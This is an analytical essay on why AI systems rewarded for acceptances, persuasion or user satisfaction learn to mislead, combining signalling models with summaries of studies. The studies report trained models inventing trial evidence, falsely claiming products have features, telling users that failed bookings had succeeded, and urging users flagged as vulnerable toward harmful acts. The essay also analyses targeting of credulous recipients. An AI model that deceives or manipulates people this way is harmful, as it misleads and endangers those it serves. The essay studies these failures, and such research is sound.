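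*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) cites a result by Lipnowski and Ravid that shows how much a system gains if it can commit to a rule for choosing its messages. If people accept only when their belief is at least 50%, and they start with a belief of 30%, a system that can commit can move 60% of them to 50% and the rest to 0, so 60% accept. The same method gives an acceptance rate of twice the starting belief for any starting belief up to 50%. A system that can't commit would always send whichever message made people more likely to accept. Its messages would then carry no information, so people would stay at 30% and none would accept.

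Cheap talk can carry information when interests partly agree. In the classic model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the system advises owners on how much of a one-day course to attend. The best amount for an owner is equally likely to be anything from none of the day to all of it, but the system's target is a tenth of a day longer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the time she attends and that side's target.

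The equations in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) imply that the system can credibly say only whether the owner's best amount is below or above 0.3 of a day. She then attends for 0.15 or 0.65 of a day, the midpoint of the reported range. If her best amount is exactly 0.3, the system's target is 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the system has no reason to shift the boundary. If its target were at least a quarter of a day above her best amount, it could not credibly tell her anything.

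A system can also make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same from either and sells each buyer at most one. The buyer therefore has no reason to doubt the seller about which good is better for her, and in Wolitzky's example this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An organiser with a bookkeeping workshop and a tax workshop could apply this by rewarding the system equally for filling a seat in either. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, since even a slight preference between the goods might determine what the seller says.

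A sender may also face a penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. For a language model, earlier training in honesty might act as such a penalty. If the penalty for recommending the workshop to an unsuited person exceeds the reward for an acceptance, the system will recommend it only to suited people, and people who know this can believe the recommendation. Raising the reward above the penalty would make the recommendation unreliable.

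### Claims that recipients can check

Recipients can learn more if the system can withhold facts but can't invent them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman on commission may report or conceal data about his product, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

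Suppose a firm sends more employees to the workshop the better it fits. Fit ranges from 1 to 5, each level is equally likely, and the system can prove the true level. If the system always says nothing, the firm assumes an average fit of 3, so the system gains by proving a fit of 4 or 5. Silence then implies an average of 2, so the system also gains by proving a 3. That lowers the average for silence to 1.5, so the system gains by proving a 2 as well. In the end, silence means a fit of 1.

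Suppose the system can prove to each of the 30 suited people on the list of 100 that the workshop suits them. It sends them the proof and they accept. The other 70 get no proof, conclude that the workshop doesn't suit them and decline. The metric is now 30 and every guest is suited, which is the honest result, and the system doesn't have to commit to anything to reach it.

But a statement can be true, checkable and still vague. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) follows Grossman and Milgrom in letting the sender disclose any set of possibilities that includes the truth. Suppose all 30 suited owners filed their last tax return late, and so did 30 others, whose delays had causes that the workshop doesn't cover. An owner knows that her return was late but can't tell whether the workshop would help. The system writes "this is for owners who filed late" to all 60. Each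 recipient correctly infers a 50% chance that the workshop would help her, and accepts. The system can't truthfully send the message to the other 40, because they didn't file late.

That brings acceptances back to 60, half of them from unsuited guests, without requiring any commitment. (Ali and colleagues cite work by Titova and Zhang on when a sender can get its best result through disclosure if the recipient has only a few possible actions.) If recipients are more sceptical and insist on proof that the workshop covers their own problem, only 30 accept. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither the system nor a recipient can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Banning false claims does not by itself determine which one occurs.

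Ali and colleagues note that full disclosure also fails if recipients aren't sure that the sender has evidence, if disclosure is costly, or if recipients are naive. Suppose the system can find proof for only half of the suited people. The 15 who receive it accept. The other 85 people include 15 who are suited, so each puts their chance of being suited at about 18% and declines. Half of the people the workshop would help stay home, although the system has hidden nothing from them.

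Personal data help senders choose which true facts to mention. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms and political campaigns that choose what to disclose based on what they have learned about each recipient. They show that senders and recipients can both benefit, since a well-chosen fact may be the one a recipient needs. They also find that requiring consent for the use of personal data makes recipients better off only if competition among senders is weak or lopsided, recipients are unwary and firms can charge different people different prices.

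### Credulous recipients

Baker's model took k, the number of acceptances that a unit of misleading wording brings in, as given, but in practice k depends on the audience. It is low if recipients know that the system recommends the workshop to everybody and discount its messages, and it can be high if they believe whatever they read. Most mailing lists probably contain both kinds of people.

Suppose a share n of recipients accept every recommendation, while the rest are rational and know the system's policy. The system can commit to a policy but can't tell who is credulous. If it recommends to all the suited people and 3/7 of the others, everyone who gets a recommendation accepts it, so 60% of all recipients accept. If it recommends to more people than that, the rational recipients stop accepting. It then does best by recommending to everyone, and only the credulous share n accepts. Recommending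 to everyone therefore gets more acceptances only if n is above 0.6. If the rational recipients require a two-thirds chance of being suited, that threshold drops to 0.45, because the more selective policy then gets at most 45% to accept.

A system that can't commit to a rule for its recommendations has much less to lose by recommending to everyone, because rational recipients already ignore its unproven recommendations. Even one credulous person on the list makes recommending to everyone worthwhile. Checkable proof doesn't remove this incentive, because the system can send proof to the 30 suited people and a bare recommendation to the other 70. If a tenth of recipients are credulous, it gets 37 acceptances instead of 30, and the extra seven all come from unsuited people.

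The 0.6 threshold also disappears if the system can identify credulous recipients. It recommends the workshop to all of them, keeps to the 3/7 policy for everyone else, and receives

n + 0.6(1 − n) = 0.6 + 0.4n.

If n is 0.02, the total is 60.8%, slightly more than the 60% from the careful policy alone. The system can now exploit credulous people and still keep the trust of the rest, because a rational recipient knows that the 3/7 policy still applies to her. Of the credulous guests, 70% are unsuited, compared with 50% of the others.

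The system doesn't need to identify credulous people reliably. Suppose it flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of rational people, regardless of suitability, and nobody knows whether they have been flagged. The system recommends to everyone it has flagged, but to only 2/7 of the unsuited people it hasn't, so that rational people who get a recommendation still believe there is a 50% chance they are suited. The share of all unsuited rational people who get a recommendation is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7, which is still 3/7, so 60% of rational people accept, along with 95% of credulous people. If 2% of people are credulous (n = 0.02), the total is 60.7%, almost as high as with perfect identification. In this model, any flag that picks out credulous people more often than others raises the total, at least while it wrongly flags no more than 3/7 of the others.

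The organiser would be unlikely to notice a rise from 60% to 60.8% in her totals. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, she would need about 59,000 people for each version of the system. Training that compares many more messages could still reward the difference, which is one reason researchers have tested whether language models learn to target vulnerable users.

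## What models learn when rewarded for persuading, selling or winning votes

A system must learn to mislead before it can learn to target people who are easily misled. Several research teams have tested this simpler first step. They rewarded language models for changing a recipient's belief or choice, or picked the replies most likely to do so, and then checked what the models wrote.

Wei and colleagues turned the textbook case of a prosecutor persuading a judge into a training task. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. In each of 1,221 cases, the system plays the prosecutor and receives a list of evidence from the trial. Another language model plays a juror who cannot see the list. The prosecutor writes three messages, and after each the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty.

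The closed list makes lies easy to find, because any witness, object or document missing from it is a fabrication. In an ordinary sales conversation, a checker may not know whether a surprising claim is false.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

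final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt.

This is an outcome-only reward because it depends on the juror's belief, not on how the prosecutor changed it. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but breaking that rule carried no penalty.

### What the prosecutor learned

The juror was either neutral, starting with a 50% belief in guilt, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming and corroborated evidence.

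Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average, and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both models shifted it by 0.86, close to the maximum possible shift of 0.9. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first message from the trained Qwen3-4B, which played the prosecutor, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and would have acquitted. The model then cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list, and pubs had no video surveillance in the period the records cover.

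The models also misrepresented real evidence more often, and they more often told the juror what probability to hold, which Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. The number of different misaligned techniques per case grew by more than 25%, but the number of fabrications grew far more. Training therefore mostly increased behavior that the models already showed occasionally.

### Why a stubborn juror attracted more lies

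By the end of training, 73% of the cases argued before the neutral juror contained a fabrication, compared with nearly all of those argued before the stubborn one. This is probably because the stubborn juror required stronger evidence. By Bayes' rule, moving a juror from 50% to 96% takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, and moving one from 10% to 96% takes evidence that is 216 times as likely. Many real cases probably don't contain evidence that strong, so a prosecutor would run out of listed evidence and have to invent more to reach 96%.

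The stubborn juror was sceptical of the prosecutor's arguments but still vulnerable to false evidence. Both jurors' instructions said, as the disclosure models assume, that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything it revealed was true. In fact, the prosecutor could invent evidence freely.

On the same 100 test cases, the stubborn juror's average final belief that the defendant was guilty was 59% with the untrained Qwen3-4B and 96% with the trained one. This confirms that the juror was not the rational recipient of the persuasion model, whose average belief does not depend on the sender's policy.

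In the workshop version of Baker's model, k stood for how well misleading wording is rewarded compared with honest matching. k was evidently high with this juror. It would have been lower with a juror who could ask to see the handwritten confession.

### Honest arguments worked too

The reward favoured some honest techniques as well as dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 transcripts in which the two models argued under various instructions, some of which limited them to a single technique. An auditing model marked which of 42 persuasion techniques each transcript used. The researchers then subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and instructions, so that a technique would not look effective just because it appeared in easy cases.

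Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the techniques most strongly associated with a high final belief. But logical argument and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) were also associated with a higher belief. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any technique caused the change.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward lets training settle on whichever effective technique is easiest to find. A prosecutor could have improved by arguing better, so the result was less inevitable than it first appears. For the same reason, an organiser can't expect a system to use honest invitations just because they work.

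The division into 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned techniques is fairly lenient, since the acceptable ones include time pressure, creating a sense of shortage, and appeals to guilt or fear. An invitation that truthfully warned that only two places remained and made the reader anxious about missing out would count as entirely aligned.

### Fabrications the model no longer recognised

A fabricated claim can be a mistake rather than a deliberate lie. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in a model's training and asked versions of the same model whether the claims were true. They asked both directly, giving the model only the case and its evidence, and in the middle of the trial, with the model still playing the prosecutor but instructed to answer truthfully for the record.

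The fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, presumably because they were more blatant. But given the same set of claims, the more heavily trained versions accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes while still playing the prosecutor.

Wei and colleagues infer that models sometimes fabricate without recognising it, which they call hallucination, and sometimes fabricate to deceive. Answers to the question asked during the trial don't cleanly separate the two, because a model that calls its own invention true may be staying in character. Answers to the direct question are better evidence because the model isn't playing a role when it gives them.

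This matters for any safeguard that relies on the model's honesty. Earlier honesty training can act like a penalty for lying, but only when the model detects that a claim is false. Even detection is not enough, because extra training that made the models almost perfect at detecting fabrications barely changed their use of misaligned techniques.

### From the courtroom to a house viewing

In the test closest to an accepted invitation, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to attend a house viewing. The seller knows about up to five features of the house, such as whether it has a garage or is quiet, and can describe them truthfully or not. Wei and colleagues had the models they had trained on trials play the seller in 211 versions of the game. Both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled. The results were similar in a second game,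 in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

Nobody had rewarded these models for getting buyers to a viewing, so the experiment shows that a habit learned in one task can carry over to another. Wei and colleagues report the seller's fabrications but no attendance rate, so it is unclear whether the fabrications brought in more buyers. The organiser's model may likewise write misleading invitations if somebody else has already trained it to persuade, even if she does not reward it for acceptances.

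The fabrication counts depend on the auditing model, which also played the juror. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of them. But those transcripts came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned techniques, so the reviewers didn't check the models that fabricated most. This may not matter much, since a fabrication such as an invented surveillance video is easy to spot.

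All the trained models were also small, although a 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 Andon Labs report on a much larger model, Claude Opus 5, in Vending-Bench 2, a test that scores a model on the money it makes running a simulated vending-machine business. The model used misaligned strategies with suppliers to get better prices. The test used a finished model, so it does not show whether the model learned to act this way from any reward for making money.

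### Sales, elections and social media

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded choices instead of reported beliefs. They trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source text in every task.

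For each source text, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all of them, using short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the messages the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments on the messages.

The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, flagged a problem in messages about 1,024 new source texts.

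| Problem flagged | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
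| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

El and Zou mostly stress the relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The standard error of that difference is roughly half a percentage point, about as large as the difference itself, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The paper's standard deviations don't account for this, because they come from running the checker three times on the same messages.

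Qwen's social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much too large an increase to be chance. But Llama's fell from about 80 posts to 57 while its posts became more popular, so training for popularity doesn't always increase disinformation.

The paper's summary also combines results from different models. It pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share, which came from Llama, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language, which both came from Qwen.

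### Whether the misleading messages won the sales

The increase in misleading pitches can't explain much of the improvement in sales. After training on choices and comments, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9% of comparisons, a gain of 5.9 points over an even split. The share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for 0.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts.

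El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, and the results support this reading. Training on choices and comments raised Qwen's share of sales to almost 58%, while its misrepresentation rate rose only from 1.17% to 1.24%. Across both models and methods, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

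The checker may have missed some of what made the pitches effective. In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material. One trained version called the materials "high-quality", and the other said they were silicone, which the product description never mentions. El and Zou treat the "high-quality" claim as a grey area and the silicone claim as misrepresentation, though either could mislead a shopper.

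The measure of disinformation is narrower and covers only messages that contain a number missing from the source. It counts a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but would miss a false claim about who planted the bomb.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This share is very close to the result with simulated shoppers.

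The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging only 49 products. If answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7 percentage points. The preference would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 descriptions from the trained model would have been misleading. The human test is therefore good evidence that training on simulated choices can produce descriptions people prefer, but it provides little evidence about whether people fall for false ones.

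### Political persuasion with human participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on people. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

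To optimise for persuasion, the researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted shift. The reward model took no account of whether the replies were accurate.

With openly available Llama models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points on the opinion scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. An AI fact-checker with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the commercial models, selection raised persuasion by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because each model's candidate replies were more alike.

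The loss of accuracy was modest, but the same trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When prompted to rely on facts and evidence, the newer version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

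Hackenburg and colleagues looked to the number of claims for an explanation. Persuasive conversations contained more claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. A model that makes more claims may draw on less reliable parts of its knowledge. But this can't fully explain the selected replies, which contained only about 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

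False claims did not seem to persuade people any better than true ones. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion. In another test, they told a Llama model to make up information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell slightly but not significantly. The test was weak because the model's accuracy changed so little.

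The trials and the political conversations therefore suggest that optimisation can produce false statements in two ways. An invented confession was probably worth more in the trials than anything on the list, so the reward directly favoured inventing one. In the political conversations, falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of whatever made the replies persuasive, and nothing in the selection discouraged them.

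If falsehoods are a by-product, the organiser could probably remove them from her invitations without losing many acceptances, but if they are what persuades people, she has to choose between being honest and getting more acceptances.

Inaccurate claims can do a lot of harm even when they are a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. A participant therefore received between six and seven inaccurate claims from the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one on average.

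Optimising for persuasion doesn't always work. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten divisive issues. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more effective than those of an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of arguments, in which one had changed people's minds more than the other, added only 0.03.

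Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse. In their experiments, imitation added almost nothing to persuasion, and the gain came from the reward model. The two results are not directly comparable, because Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model on preferences while Hackenburg and colleagues used predictions to select replies. The smaller study also had only about 167 readers per group, too few to rule out a gain of 0.2 standard deviations from the last stage.

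### From a preferred message to a real acceptance

None of these experiments rewarded a system for getting real people to accept an invitation. The pairwise choices in El and Zou's study come closest in form, but declining both offers was not an option.

Suppose the organiser shows two invitations, A and B, to 100 people. Sixty slightly prefer A but would not come to the workshop either way. The other 40 prefer B, and ten of them would accept B but decline A. A wins the comparison by 60 to 40, but B brings in ten more guests. The comparison counts all 100 preferences equally, although the choice of invitation affects attendance only among people who are close to saying yes.

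If preferences and acceptances depended on the same quality in a message, which is untested, the human result could be used to roughly estimate the effect on acceptances. A win rate of 56.2% gives the trained model odds of winning of 1.28 to 1. Multiplying the odds of acceptance by 1.28 would raise an acceptance rate of 5% to about 6.3%, which would be a valuable improvement for the organiser.

An invitation is also more like a short message than a conversation. In the political experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The results for conversations may therefore overstate how much an invitation could influence a shopkeeper.

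Beliefs can also fade before people act on them. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained only about 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. If an invitation goes out a month before the workshop, some people may accept because of a belief they no longer hold by the Saturday. A count of acceptances would include them even if they don't attend.

Results with simulated recipients also vary widely between tasks. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In one test, the model encouraged a simulated person to eat less meat, and in another it played a con artist asking for donations. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25.

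Refusals explain part of the disagreement between the tests, because a model that declines to play the con artist scores zero however persuasive it is. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. An organiser who chose a model by its score on one test would know little about how it would perform on her invitations.

Simulated recipients are also limited to the information in their instructions and the messages. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real people might produce less misbehaviour, because people can use outside knowledge to spot and penalise made-up claims. For example, a shopkeeper who attended last year's workshop would know that no investors came. The simulated juror had no such information, and its instructions told it to believe the evidence.

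## Conditions under which misleading messages raise the outcome

The false claim about investors may put off a shopkeeper who knows it is false but persuade her neighbour. Its effect on the total depends on how many people discover the truth before the organiser counts, and on whether the system loses anything afterwards.

Suppose a misleading invitation brings B acceptances per 100 people who believe it, and D per 100 people who discover the truth in time. Let c be the share who discover it, H the number of acceptances per 100 that an honest invitation would bring, and L any later loss that counts against the system's score. The misleading invitation raises the score if

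(1 − c)B + cD − L > H.

In the original example, honest invitations brought 35 acceptances and invitations with the false claim about investors brought 72. Suppose only 10 in 100 people still accept after discovering the lie. If nobody discovers it and the system has no later losses, the misleading invitation does better, by 72 acceptances to 35.

### Claims that the recipient cannot check

The more effective a lie is, the more checking it takes to stop it from raising the outcome. The lie about investors still raises the outcome until c, the share of recipients who check, reaches about 60%. A lie that brought only 40 acceptances from 100 believers would stop raising it once 17% of recipients checked.

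*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which the user could not check anything during the conversation. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error that only the chatbot can see, with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. A language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

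The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mentioned the error. Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved properly in this task, but within a few rounds it learned to hide the failure. Sometimes it reported that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

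This is good evidence that training can teach a model to lie about something the user can't see. It is weaker evidence about how much it mattered that the error was hidden, because no version of the task let users see it. The tool also failed every time, so the chatbot never had a real success to report.

In a related test, Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations, including the error hidden from users, and remove the harmful ones from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to report false bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, perhaps because the chatbot could discourage users without making a false statement, for example by asking about the weather.

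A hard outcome, such as bookings in the airline's records, would have prevented the false reports in this task, because telling a user that she had a seat would not have raised the score. Counting recorded acceptances would not prevent lies about what the organiser's workshop offers, because those lies can produce real acceptances.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured false claims about what a product offers. A shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B had information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and compared its claims before and after training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

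| What the assistant knew | Claimed that the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. They infer that it had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about what was true. Asking the model whether its own claims are true might therefore be a better safeguard here than with Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, which sometimes accepted their own fabrications.

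The false claims would be much less persuasive to a customer who knew how often the assistant made them. Suppose that 30% of products have the feature, the assistant always knows which ones, and the customer knows the rates in the table. A claim that the product has the feature would raise her estimate from 30% to 76% before training, but only to 38% after training. If she buys only when she thinks the chance is at least 50%, only the untrained assistant can persuade her. Misleading messages therefore work best while recipients overestimate the sender's honesty.

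Customers in this experiment could not check the feature in any condition, so the experiment, like the booking task, does not directly measure the effect of checking. Letting a randomly chosen half of the customers look up the feature would measure it.

### Outcomes counted before the truth comes out

Recipients may also discover the truth by waiting. Nobody on the mailing list can be sure on Thursday whether investors will come, but every guest knows by Saturday afternoon. If the organiser counts acceptances on Thursday, c is close to 0. If she waits until Saturday evening and counts only guests who would accept again, c is close to 1, and the misleading invitation scores about 10, compared with 35 for the honest one.

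The shopping assistants came from an experiment that varied this timing. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, play customers who each needed a product with a particular feature. Each customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had given better service. In one version of the training data, customers gave this feedback immediately, while in another they first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

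The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

After training on immediate feedback with a standard reinforcement-learning method, Llama-2-7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value to customers was −0.71. Because only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training on the later feedback raised the average value to 0.18.

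For example, a customer needed the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The cheapest set known to have 8K resolution cost $1,438, while the resolution of a $1,010 set was unspecified. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on later feedback recommended the $1,438 set.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, 100 for each version. Participants received a requirement, read the assistant's answers and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

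| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the truth (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the truth (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the truth, participants liked the two assistants about equally. The difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce with 100 people in each group. Ratings collected only at that point would give no reason to prefer the honest assistant and, if anything, would favor the other one.

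Sales figures could hide the problem in the same way. Suppose each assistant sells 100 products and customers return them at the regret rates in the table. The sales counts are equal, but customers keep 36 of the misleading assistant's products and 77 of the more honest one's. This is an inference, since the training rewarded customers' preferences, not the number of sales.

The experiment is the most direct evidence for any of the conditions, because it changed what customers knew when they gave feedback and then measured the effect on real people. It is limited, however, because the participants spent no money of their own, read answers the assistants had written in advance, and saw only ten shopping scenarios. The customers in the training data were also simulated, although in a separate check their choices between shops matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios.

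Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for expecting later feedback to be more accurate. Suppose a person's total benefit is a sum over time, with each period counting γ times as much as the one before. If somebody compares two systems after N periods, the measured difference in benefit is within

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ)

of the true difference, where R is the gap between the best and worst possible results in one period. If γ is 0.9 and a period is a week, waiting ten more weeks cuts the largest possible error by about 65%. The formula covers only what has not happened yet. It assumes that people can correctly judge what has already happened.

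A failure in the same experiment shows why that assumption matters. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones for $950 and $770. An assistant trained on later feedback described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. In this version of the training, buyers learned only about the product they had bought, so the feedback could not penalize the false claim. The purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1.

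Waiting would not give the organiser the missing information. Guests find out on Saturday that no investors have come, but not what else they might have done with the day. If the invitation falsely said that a free online course was full, a guest might enjoy the workshop and never learn that the course would have suited her better.

Earlier evidence comes from people who judged answers under a time limit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect reward led language models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right, in both question answering and programming. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common way of training models on people's preferences. The researchers also trained models with a reward they earned only if their answer was correct or their program passed every test.

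With this reward, the models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The explanations in the question-answering task were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure. The result supports the idea that scoring people's judgements before the truth is known encourages misleading answers. But the researchers changed the whole reward, not just its timing, so this is a less precise test than the experiment with shopping assistants.

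It also suggests that an honest system may have trouble getting people it could help to accept its invitations. A system scored only on whether guests benefit would learn whom to invite, but it might write dull invitations that those people decline, unless the score also counted people who didn't attend.

### Recipients who are easy to mislead and easy to recognise

In the model of credulous recipients, a system gained by identifying them, and identifying them matters even more when a misleading message makes everyone else less likely to accept. Suppose a misleading invitation raises the acceptance rate from 35% to 90% among the credulous 2% of a list, but lowers it from 35% to 20% among everyone else. Sending it to the whole list cuts total acceptances from 35 to about 21 per 100 recipients. If the system sends it only to the credulous 2% and sends the rest an honest invitation, the total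 rises to about 36.

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce such a strategy. In their task, simulated users tell a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as smoking, gambling or theft. The chatbot also receives notes that describe some users as gullible or dependent on it and others as independent. Users in the first group reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while those in the second respond to harmful advice as most people would.

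When only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Changing only the notes about a user could change its answer. A model trained with 10% vulnerable users received the same message from a man trying to stay off methamphetamine, with two different sets of notes about him. It urged him to take some to get through his shifts when the notes described him as dependent, and advised him against it with the other notes.

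*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, an online post about the experiments, reports that the harm to vulnerable users hardly depended on their share of the population. The researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more. If 2% of recipients are vulnerable, an organiser with a list of 100 people would have about two, probably too few for a system to learn a pattern from, while a company that sends a million invitations would have 20,000.

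The way the researchers chose examples may also have given vulnerable users more influence. If the researchers picked the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations pooled together, and vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, then that 2% of users could have supplied up to 32% of the good examples, compared with a weight of only 2% in a plain average of all ratings.

#### Why averages hid the harm

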